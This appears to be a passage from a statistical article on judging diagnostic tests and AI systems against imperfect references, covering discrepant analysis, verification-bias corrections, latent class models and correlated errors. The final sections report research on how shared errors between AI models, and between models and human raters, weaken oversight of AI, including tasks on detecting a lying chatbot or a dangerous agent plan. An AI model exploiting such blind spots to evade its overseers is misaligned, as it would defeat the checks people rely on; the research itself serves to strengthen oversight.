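A fixed reference doesn't have this problem. Subtil and colleagues show that if the tests err independently and the new test has some value, scoring it against an older test may understate its sensitivity and specificity but never overstates them. The same holds for a reference that combines two older tests by a fixed rule. A regulator who worries about exaggerated claims might reasonably prefer estimates that err low. But if the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the estimates can be too high, as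 with the 92.9% in the 100-patient table.

For these fixed references, Subtil and colleagues can also split the error into a part due to the reference's flaws and a part due to the tests making errors on the same cases. They can't do this for discrepant analysis, because the new test's result helps determine the reference.

The charge of being unscientific adds to the charge of bias because the study can't show how large its bias is. If shared errors were known to be rare and the arbiter known to be good, a circular reference would still give nearly the right number, and rejecting it would be pedantic. But the study can't show that either condition holds. In the 100-patient example, the laboratory finds 94 infections, and it would find the same 94 if both tests had missed 60 people instead of 6.

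### Whether specificity escapes

Defenders could accept most of this argument and still use the method to estimate specificity. Green and colleagues found only a small bias in specificity, the score that comparison with culture had understated for the new chlamydia tests. In the 100-patient example, resolution also corrects the specificity completely, from 97.4% to 100%.

In most screening studies, healthy people far outnumber infected ones, so a few shared misses hardly change specificity. Six missed infections among 906 people listed as healthy have almost no effect on it, but six missing from a list of 100 infections have a large effect on sensitivity.

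A small error in specificity can matter a great deal to patients. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are infected. The new test finds 90 of them and gives false alarms for 198 of the 9,900 others, a specificity of 98%. Culture gives no false alarms, so it disagrees with the new test on all 198. Another DNA-copying test is used to settle the disagreements. It confirms all the real infections, but it also reacts to some of the contamination that set off the new test and confirms 99 of the false alarms.

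The apparent specificity is 99%, only one point too high. But the clinic now believes that 189 of the new test's 288 positive results, or 66%, are real infections. Only 90 are, or 31%, so most of the people the clinic diagnoses with a sexually transmitted infection don't have it.

The same arbiter would distort the results much less where infection is common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people were infected and the tests behaved in the same way, 96% of positive results would be judged real, when the true share was 92%. This fits Lipman and Astles' warning about positive predictive value. It also means the defence of specificity depends on the arbiter as well as on the small number of shared misses. A second test built on the same chemistry is a poor choice of arbiter, though it may be the easiest for a laboratory to find.

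### What the FDA asks for and what laboratories do

The FDA sided with the critics. Its 2003 draft calls the method "discrepant resolution" and describes it as "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. The final version, from 2007, defines a reference standard as one that doesn't consider the new test's result, which rules out a resolved table. A manufacturer may combine several older tests into a reference, and may run some of them only when earlier ones call for it, but the new test's result can't help decide which ones are run.

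Manufacturers may still retest disputed specimens, although the FDA's draft guidance calls it statistically unnecessary. They should publish the original table of agreements and disagreements, describe the comparison test, and give the agreement figures with confidence intervals. If they retest, they can list the arbiter's results separately and mark them as not available for specimens on which the two tests agreed. The FDA doesn't think it helps to repeat the new test or the older test on the disputed specimens. The guidance is not binding, and it allows alternatives that satisfy the law.

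The recommended figures depend on the mix of patients tested, as the FDA admits. If the group of 220 had contained four times as many healthy patients, the new test's agreement with the older test's positives would have been 76.8% instead of 90.9%, with no change in how either test performs. A hospital with a different mix of patients therefore can't assume it will see the published agreement. Still, readers are less likely to mistake the figure for accuracy when it is called "agreement" than when it is called "sensitivity".

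Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) followed this approach closely in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*. They compared a new system that looks for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one, the BioFire FilmArray panel. They had valid results from both systems for 1,482 newly collected swabs, and also tested 240 frozen ones. The two systems disagreed 86 times, counting each virus or bacterium separately. An independent laboratory, which didn't know the original results, retested the disputed specimens with a third system. Its results matched the new system's in 55 disputes and the established system's in 31.

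Including that result in the headline figures would have made the new system look better, and its manufacturer funded the study. Tai and colleagues reported the third system's verdicts but did not reclassify any results. They reasoned that the third system had seen only disputed specimens and had its own targets and detection limits, so it couldn't show which system was right.

The decision made a large difference for rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, the group that the new system detected most often. Among the newly collected swabs, the new system detected 172 of the 188 cases that the established system found (91.5% agreement). The third system was also negative in 13 of the 16 cases that the new system had apparently missed, and positive in two of the five that only the new system had detected. Reclassifying these 15 results would have left 177 cases, of which the new system detected 174,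 for an apparent sensitivity of 98.3%.

Other investigators do recalculate agreement after following up disputed results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 disputed results and reported that the panel's agreement on positives improved to 95.3%. It left 34 of the disputes unresolved, five because too little specimen remained. Resolving only the disagreements can raise even a coin flip's measured agreement, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of the panel's accuracy.

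Tai and colleagues were also cautious because the swabs had been stored longer by the time the third system tested them. If some of the genetic material had broken down, the third system would tend to find nothing. It agreed with the new system in 15 of the 21 disputes over rhinoviruses and enteroviruses. An arbiter that found nothing in any disputed swab would have agreed with the new system in 16.

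## The case for checking a sample of the agreements

An investigator can answer most of these criticisms by having the arbiter also check a random sample of the agreed cases, as researchers did in one comparison of an AI with urgent-care doctors. The investigator can then use the sample to estimate how common shared errors are.

At a second hypothetical hospital, an AI and a radiologist read 1,000 images and disagree on 200. A panel that makes no mistakes finds the AI right on 120 of these and the radiologist right on 80. The panel also reads a random sample of 100 of the 800 images on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, and finds that both were wrong on 10.

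Discrepant analysis would put the AI's accuracy at 92% and the radiologist's at 88%. But if 10% of the sampled agreements are wrong, then about 80 of the 800 agreements are wrong and 720 are right. The AI's accuracy is therefore (720 + 120)/1,000, or 84%, and the radiologist's is (720 + 80)/1,000, or 80%, so the gap is still four points.

Pooling without weights the 300 images that the panel read would put the AI's accuracy at 70% (it was right on 120 disputed images and 90 agreed ones). It would also more than triple the gap, because disputes make up two-thirds of those images but only a fifth of the full 1,000.

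| | AI | Radiologist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All agreements counted as correct** | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| **Checked images pooled without weights** | 70% | 56.7% | 13.3 points |
| **Corrected** | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

### The Begg and Greenes correction

The error in the middle row is verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983. The analyst first sorts the cases by their pattern of test results. Within each pattern, the checked cases give an estimate of how often the condition is present. The analyst multiplies that share by the total number of cases with the pattern, checked or not, and adds up the results. For a single yes/no test,

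sensitivity = *N*₊*p*₊/(*N*₊*p*₊ + *N*₋*p*₋)

where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of checked people in each group who have the disease.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply the formula to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. The definitive test, angiography, is invasive, and only 471 of the patients had it. Doctors ordered angiography for 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one.

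| Scan result | Patients | Checked | Diseased, among checked | Estimated diseased, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 1,423 | 427 | 195 | 650 |
| **Negative** | 1,265 | 44 | 5 | 144 |

Among the checked patients, the scan found 195 of 200 cases of disease, a sensitivity of 97.5%, but cleared only 39 of 271 healthy people, a specificity of 14.4%. After correction, the sensitivity is 82% and the specificity is 59%. A cardiologist who saw only the uncorrected figures would overestimate both how much disease the scan catches and how many healthy people it flags.

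Weighting individual cases gives the same correction. Each agreed image at the second hospital had a one-in-eight chance of being checked, so each checked one counts as eight. Every disputed image was certain to be checked, so each counts once. The AI's weighted total is 120 + (8 × 90), or 840 out of 1,000, as before. Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each weight is one divided by the chance of being checked.

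The two versions can give different answers when the analyst adjusts for many recorded details, such as age and symptoms. The first then needs a model of who has the disease, and the second a model of who gets checked. Arifin and Yusof also describe a method that combines the two and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is right. An investigator who plans an audit has an advantage over one who inherits hospital records, because the planner sets the chances of checking and so knows the weights exactly.

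The patterns can include results from more than one test. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests in a prostate cancer study. An AI and an expert giving yes/no answers can produce four patterns: both positive, both negative, only the AI positive, and only the expert positive.

Meier had earlier proposed sampling the agreements but gave no method for calculating the results. Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to analyse this four-pattern design in a 1999 report, which became a journal article in 2001. In their invented example, 3,000 specimens get both a new test and a reference test, and an error-free arbiter tests 200 specimens from each pattern.

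| Pattern | Specimens | Diseased, of 200 tested | Estimated diseased, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both positive** | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| **Only new test positive** | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| **Only reference positive** | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| **Both negative** | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test found 1,950 of the estimated 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Scoring it against the reference test alone would give 90%. Discrepant analysis with the same perfect arbiter would give 98.6%, because it would count the 90 healthy specimens in the first row as detected disease and leave out the 60 diseased specimens that the new test missed in the last row.

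Hawkins and colleagues calculate that these 800 arbiter tests give as precise an answer as about 1,450 tests on specimens chosen without regard to pattern. Their method also doesn't need to assume that the two tests err independently, because the sample measures shared errors directly, whatever their cause.

### How many agreements to check

Ten errors among 100 checked agreements are compatible with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across all 800 agreed images, that means between 39 and 141 shared errors, which puts the AI's accuracy at about 78% to 88% and the radiologist's at about 74% to 84%. Although these intervals overlap, the AI's lead on these images isn't in doubt, because each shared error lowers both accuracies by the same amount.

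To generalise from these 1,000 images to future patients, the hospital has to allow for chance in which images it collected. This barely changes the margin of error on the AI's accuracy, which is still about five percentage points either way, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from checking only 100 of the agreements. Checking another 100 agreed images would reduce that margin much more than collecting another 1,000 unchecked images.

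The approximate margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × *g* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*)

where *g* is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, *r* is the rate of shared errors among those agreements, and *m* is the number of agreements checked. With 80% agreement, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Rate of shared errors among agreements | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
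|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 47 | 130 | 292 |
| **10%** | 89 | 246 | 553 |
| **20%** | 157 | 437 | 983 |

These numbers hold however large the pool of agreed cases is, so checking a sample saves the largest share of the work in big studies. Small pools need fewer checks. The second hospital, with only 800 agreed images, would need to check about 330 of them, instead of 553, for a margin of two points. Since *r* is unknown at the start, an investigator might check 50 or 100 agreements first and use the result to decide how many more to check.

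The formula fails when the arbiter finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero, but we can still bound the error rate. If a share *r* of the agreements is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *m* contains no errors is (1 − *r*)ᵐ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*m*, so higher rates are implausible. If the panel had found no errors in its 100 agreed images, up to 3% of the 800, or 24 images, could still be wrong, and the AI's accuracy could be as low as 89.6% instead of 92%. To show that shared errors inflate the accuracy by no more than one point, the panel would have to check about 240 agreements and find every one correct.

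Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy because it can depend on a few missed cases. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) imagine a cancer scan given to 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, so each cancer found in that group represents ten.

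| Cancers found among 40 biopsies after a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A single patient can therefore change the sensitivity by ten points or more. The 100% in the last row is unreliable because, by the same reasoning as before, up to about 7% of people with normal scans could have cancer even though 40 biopsies found none. At a rate of 7%, the sensitivity would be about 70%.

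Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. In a 2004 study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. One missed case would have cut it to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% were checked. The corrected estimates of overall test performance were close to the truth on average, but no more precise than those from a fully checked study of 100 people.

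The uncorrected sensitivity in the scan example, 91%, varies less but is wrong, so the correction is still worth making. An investigator who cares about sensitivity should put most of the extra checks into the cases that both readers called negative, and should publish the interval with the estimate.

### When the checked cases aren't typical

Multiplying by eight assumes that the 100 agreed images the panel read resemble the 700 it didn't. Random selection ensures this, apart from chance differences. Without it, the correction works only if the chance of checking a case depends solely on information the investigator has recorded and adjusted for. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand, because the information that would reveal a failure is missing by definition.

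Doctors and auditors have good reasons to pick cases non-randomly. A surgeon can biopsy a bright spot on a scan but has no target when the scan is clear. A careful auditor with time to check 100 images may pick the ones that look hard.

Suppose the second hospital's 800 agreements consist of 200 hard images, of which 50 are wrong, and 600 easy ones, of which 30 are wrong. The auditor checks 80 hard images and finds 20 errors, then checks 20 easy ones and finds 1. Multiplying the 21 errors by eight to scale from 100 images to 800 gives an estimate of 168 shared errors instead of the actual 80, and an estimated AI accuracy of 75.2% instead of 84%.

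The hospital can correct this if someone marked every image as hard or easy beforehand. Each checked hard image then represents 2.5 images, and each checked easy image represents 30. The estimate becomes (20 × 2.5) + (1 × 30) = 80 shared errors, which is correct. But it depends heavily on the single error found among the 20 easy images. If the auditor had found none, the estimated accuracy would have been 87%.

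Multiple imputation uses recorded information more flexibly. A statistical model predicts each missing verdict from everything known about the case, and the analyst fills in the gaps many times with plausible values instead of once with a best guess. The analyst then calculates the accuracy in each completed dataset, averages the results, and includes the spread between datasets in the margin of error. Arifin and Yusof completed the heart-scan data 85 times and got a sensitivity of 80%, close to the 82% from the Begg and Greenes formula. Both methods rest on the same assumption, so their agreement isn't evidence for it.

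If nobody recorded why the auditor picked certain cases, an investigator can only estimate how much the selection could matter. One approach, which Zhou developed from Begg and Greenes' method, is to assume that cases of one kind were *k* times as likely to be checked as the others, and to try a range of values for *k*. At the second hospital, the panel found 10 wrong agreements and 90 right ones. If wrong agreements were twice as likely to be picked, the 10 count as 5, the shared-error rate is 5/95, and the AI's accuracy is 87.8%. If they were half as likely to be picked, the 10 count as 20, the rate is 20/110, and the accuracy is 77.5%.

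The assumption affects the sensitivity estimate in the heart-scan data. Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model in which a patient's chance of having angiography could depend on the disease itself, perhaps because doctors noticed signs they didn't write down. With this model, the estimated sensitivity fell from 82% (confidence interval 68% to 93%) to 71% (62% to 80%). The intervals overlap a good deal, and the records don't show which model is right. An AI audit can avoid this problem by choosing at random which agreed cases to check.

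The same arbiter also needs to check both the agreements and the disagreements. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray and most patients with a negative result had a phone call about a week later. A phone call can miss small fractures. When they corrected the figures using 181 patients who had an X-ray despite a negative result, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful. A hospital could miss errors in the same way if a senior panel judged the disagreements and a junior doctor glanced over the agreements.

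Even a single arbiter can distort the result. Suppose the panel errs on 5% of agreed images. It would wrongly reject 36 of the 720 correct agreements and wrongly pass 4 of the 80 shared errors. The estimate would then be 112 shared errors instead of 80, and the AI's estimated accuracy would be 80.8% instead of 84%. When shared errors are rare, most of those the panel reports may be its own mistakes. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues counted 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients get the definitive test, but they conclude that more research is needed to tell whether sending a fallible arbiter a sample of the agreed cases removes the bias.

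### An audit of labels written by an AI

*TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar V, 2026) used a weighted sample to estimate how many labels in a dataset were wrong. The dataset contains 18,485 clips from Tamil telephone calls, each labeled by whether the speaker had finished talking or only paused. A simple rule produced the first labels, and an AI model that could listen to the audio then replaced them with its own. For the audit, one person listened to 197 clips without seeing any labels.

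The final labels were 99.3% accurate where the rule and the AI agreed and 93.5% accurate where they differed. Agreed clips make up 62.3% of the test set and disputed clips 37.7%, so the overall accuracy is (0.623 × 99.3%) + (0.377 × 93.5%), or 97.1%.

Those percentages fit one error among 135 agreed clips and four among 62 disputed ones, which implies a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Discrepant analysis, which counts every agreement as correct, would have given about 97.5%. It would have done almost no harm here because the rule and the AI work in very different ways and rarely made the same mistake, but Santhoshkumar V could only know that after checking some agreements.

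The audit has weaknesses. Santhoshkumar V drew the 197 clips according to their source and original label, and weighting them by agreement assumes that the agreed and disputed clips in the sample were otherwise typical. The listener also mislabeled three clips. Seven AI models unanimously contradicted those labels, and Santhoshkumar V corrected them after a second listen showed that the models were right. The corrections were probably justified, but rechecking only the clips on which the models disagree with the listener can only raise the models' scores. Replaying some of the clips on which the models and the listener all agreed would have made the check fairer.

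### References that leave the AI out

Checking a sample of the agreements still requires an arbiter better than both the AI and the expert. Where none exists, investigators can combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) defines this as a fixed rule that turns each combination of test results into a diagnosis. Every patient is meant to have the same tests, which don't include the one under evaluation.

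A rule that combines two tests can count a patient as diseased if either test is positive or only if both are. The "either" rule misses fewer diseased patients but creates more false alarms, and the "both" rule does the reverse. For example, researchers evaluating a rapid test for trichomoniasis believed that culture missed some infections, so they counted patients as infected if either culture or microscopy was positive.

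The choice can matter a lot when disease is uncommon. In the main example of Subtil and colleagues, the new test's apparent sensitivity was 49% under the "either" rule and 85% under the "both" rule. Among 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are infected, the "either" rule lists 840 infected people and about 878 healthy ones. The new test correctly gives most of these healthy people a negative result, but the study counts each of those results as a miss. The "both" rule lists only 360 infected people, but it adds just 23 healthy ones. For estimating sensitivity, keeping healthy people off the list matters more than including every infected person.

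Naaktgeboren and colleagues stress that extra tests help only if they correct each other's errors. If microscopy finds the same infections as culture, adding microscopy does not help. Once the tests have found all the real cases, any further test can only add false positives.

A composite can also share errors with the test under evaluation. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test has 80% sensitivity and the reference detects half of all infections with no false positives. If the two err independently, comparing them gives the correct 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the comparison gives 96%. Adding a second, less specific test to the reference under the "either" rule lowers the estimate to 53%, which is even further from the true value.

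Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) note in *Effect of dependent errors* that shared errors increase agreement between a test and its reference but don't necessarily inflate the test's estimated accuracy. The reference's independent mistakes lower the estimate, and either effect may be larger. An investigator who builds a reference from three radiologists to evaluate an AI trained on radiologists' reports can't easily predict which effect will be larger.

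### Inferring accuracy from agreement alone

Latent class models do without a reference altogether. They treat the truth as something nobody observes and infer it from how often the tests agree. A simple version shows how this is possible. Suppose three readers answer yes/no questions, make mistakes independently, and err equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ for their accuracies. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so readers 1 and 2 agree at a rate of

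*g*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

which can be rearranged as

2*g*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

Each of the three pairs gives an equation like this one. Combining them gives

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*g*₁₂ − 1)(2*g*₁₃ − 1)/(2*g*₂₃ − 1)

The right-hand side contains only agreement rates, which anyone can count. If the readers' accuracies are 84%, 80% and 80%, the pairs agree on 70.4%, 70.4% and 68% of cases, and the formula gives 84% for the first reader. The agreement rates would be the same if every reader were wrong as often as it is now right, so the analyst has to assume that the readers are better than chance.

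In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which allows more than two answers and gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of case. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, perhaps from a majority vote. It then estimates each rater's reliability from that guess, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

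Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if investigators apply them to two populations. One population gives three independent numbers: the shares of people who are positive on both tests, on the first only and on the second only. The five unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence of the disease. A second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six numbers and six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains that a single population is enough when there are three tests.

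*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the method's three requirements: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests' errors must be independent. An AI might well fail the second requirement, for instance if one hospital uses a different scanner or sees more advanced disease.

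The third requirement causes the most trouble. At the second hospital, the AI is right on 84% of images and the radiologist on 80%. They agree on 80% of images, but would agree on only 70.4% if their errors were independent. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test that is right 80% of the time and errs independently of both. The formula then gives these results.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
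|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 84% | 91.2% |
| **Radiologist** | 80% | 86.4% |
| **Blood test** | 80% | 74.7% |

The method wrongly counts the extra agreement between the AI and the radiologist as evidence that both are accurate, and it lowers the blood test's estimated accuracy for disagreeing with them. The estimated accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the hospital can't discover the problem by checking how well the model fits.

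*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that independence is often a poor assumption for medical tests, and there is evidence that AI systems and experts also tend to fail on the same cases. Some statistical models allow for dependence, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which different models of this kind fitted the data well and gave different estimates of accuracy. *Latent Class Analysis*, which examines tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, says that two common forms of dependence are usually very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

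Analysts can still make a reasoned guess about which tests fail together. In *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, Kadane (2026) groups tests by their biology, allows any kind of dependence within a group and assumes independence between groups. Of the 3,551 people in his data, who each had four chlamydia tests, 59 were positive on both DNA-copying tests and negative on the other two. Two positive results are strong evidence of infection if the DNA-copying tests err independently, but they may be little better than one if the same contamination can set off both. Kadane puts these two tests in one group and warns that a different grouping could lead to rather different results.

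*Latent Class Analysis* suggests a partial gold standard as a remedy, which means getting definitive results for some of the people. Checking a random sample of the agreements would serve that purpose, since it shows directly how often the tests are wrong together. But an investigator who can get such a sample could instead use the Begg and Greenes correction, which needs far fewer assumptions than a latent class model.

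### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these methods need a person or a test that can attempt the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) deals with questions that are too broad for any single expert. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say confidently that it isn't a heart condition. The paper shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such answers, which it calls complementary labels.

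Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The investigator picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the investigator has the right answer. Otherwise, the investigator has ruled out one wrong answer.

An AI that chose the right answer can never have chosen the one that was ruled out. An AI that chose a wrong answer had a 1/(*K* − 1) chance of choosing that particular one, because the investigator picked the specialist at random. The share of rejections that hit the AI's answer is therefore (1 − accuracy)/(*K* − 1), and

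accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × (share of rejections that hit the AI's answer)

Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses, and specialists rule one out in each of 1,000 cases. If the AI chose the rejected diagnosis in 20 of them, its accuracy is 1 − (9 × 0.02), or 82%.

Each rejection provides little information, so the method needs many of them. The margin of error in this example is about eight points either way, compared with 2.4 points if the investigator had 1,000 full answers. Yin and colleagues' formula shows that matching that precision takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy times as many rejections as full answers, which is nearly 11 times as many here. With four possible answers (*K* = 4), it would take about 3.4 times as many.

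The occasional confirmations make the estimate more precise. If an investigator sends 1,000 ten-way questions to random specialists, about 100 will come back with the right answer and 900 with a rejection. The confirmations alone give a margin of about 7.5 points, and the rejections alone give about eight. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, which reduces the margin to between five and six points.

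This approach avoids the problem of shared errors, since it doesn't count an answer as correct just because the AI and an expert both gave it. Its weak point is that the formula multiplies the specialists' mistakes. If specialists wrongly reject 5% of the cases that belong to their field, the estimate for the ten-way example falls from 82% to about 78%.

Choosing the specialist at random matters just as much. A hospital would naturally send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist rather than a dermatologist. Specialists would then mostly rule out tempting answers, which an AI is also most likely to choose when it is wrong, so the AI's accuracy would look lower than it is.

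## How often AI and experts make the same mistake

When a study hasn't checked any of the cases where the AI and the experts agreed, readers have to guess how many of those cases both got wrong. Depending on that number, the uncorrected accuracy could be nearly right or many points too high. In the comparisons that allow a calculation, AI systems and people failed together about 1.3 to 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

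### Equal accuracy, different overlap

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each misread 100 of 1,000 X-rays, so both are 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, they will both misread about 10 of the X-rays.

| Independent errors | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 810 | 90 |
| **AI wrong** | 90 | 10 |

Now suppose they have the same accuracies but tend to misread the same X-rays.

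| Overlapping errors | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 855 | 45 |
| **AI wrong** | 45 | 55 |

As agreement rises from 82% to 91%, the number of shared errors rises from 10 to 55. Half of the 90 extra agreements are wrong. This always happens on yes/no questions when the two accuracies stay fixed, because every extra shared error comes with exactly one extra shared correct answer. Discrepant analysis with a perfect arbiter would give an accuracy of 91% in the first case and 95.5% in the second.

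Statisticians often measure the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both sides fail on exactly the same cases. If the error rates are *u* and *v*,

shared-error rate = *uv* + φ√(*u*(1 − *u*)*v*(1 − *v*))

In the second table φ is 0.5, so the formula gives a shared-error rate of 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.09), or 5.5%. This rate can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, so even a strong correlation reduces overall accuracy only slightly if either side is almost always right.

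### Why the errors overlap

The most direct cause of shared mistakes is training. If radiologists regularly miss a certain kind of shadow, an AI trained on their reports may learn to miss it too. Language models never see most hospitals' labels, but they learn from text people wrote. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, warn that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

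Errors can also overlap when neither side has learned anything from the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 X-rays are easy and 200 are hard. The AI and the radiologist each misread 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Each still misreads 100 in total. But they share 2 errors on the easy X-rays and 18 on the hard ones, for a total of 20, twice the 10 we would expect if their errors were independent across all 1,000.

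Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that one could catch another's mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

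A third cause is that people and models can pick up the same false beliefs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how language models repeat widespread human misconceptions. People and models may also be misled by the same wording. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that each type of mistake makes up roughly the same share of language models' errors on reasoning tasks as of people's.

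These resemblances are only suggestive. Amoei and colleagues point out that a doctor and a model may both be prone to fixing on a first impression, but they may do so with different patients. Only comparing them on the same cases can show how often both are wrong.

Finally, AI and experts can agree more often when one has seen the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. A study that allows such contact will therefore find more agreement, but the extra agreement is not evidence that the answers are right.

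### Errors shared between AI models

Researchers have measured how often models share mistakes with each other more thoroughly than how often they share them with people, since thousands of model answers are already public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

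| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helm** | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| **HuggingFace** | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Even two models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong option more often than if they guessed at random.

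Kim and colleagues' measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a broader one. They started from an older measure called error consistency,

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap)/(1 − expected overlap)

where overlap is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected value assumes independence. For the second table of X-rays, that is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5.

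Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, which exaggerates similarity when there are many options. Goel and colleagues count such pairs as disagreements and also use the probability each model gives to every option. Under their rule, two independent models that are each right on 60% of ten-option questions should agree on about 38% of the questions, with both right on 36% and both choosing the same wrong answer on just under 2%.

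Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, grouped them by accuracy, and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions they tried, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The two papers are not fully independent, because Goel and colleagues took their models from the same HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used.

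*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Agreement between two AI models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. But none of these figures measures how often an AI shares an expert's mistakes.

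### Errors shared between AI and people

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and models on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a chatbot was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. The human answer was the most common choice among three raters working without AI help. It was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

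If all the questions had been yes/no, discrepant analysis with a perfect arbiter would have put Sonnet's accuracy at 87% instead of 65%. This is close to a worst case, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and models find difficult, and their raters were members of the public, not experts.

Raters and Sonnet got the same questions wrong more often when the raters had AI help. Unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%, so the share of all questions that both got wrong rose from 22% to about 27.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the comparison to prove cause and effect.

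Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also used lay raters and found that people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions. Many of the questions the model missed were also hard for people, although the model's errors and people's errors differed more on two of the three deception-detection tests.

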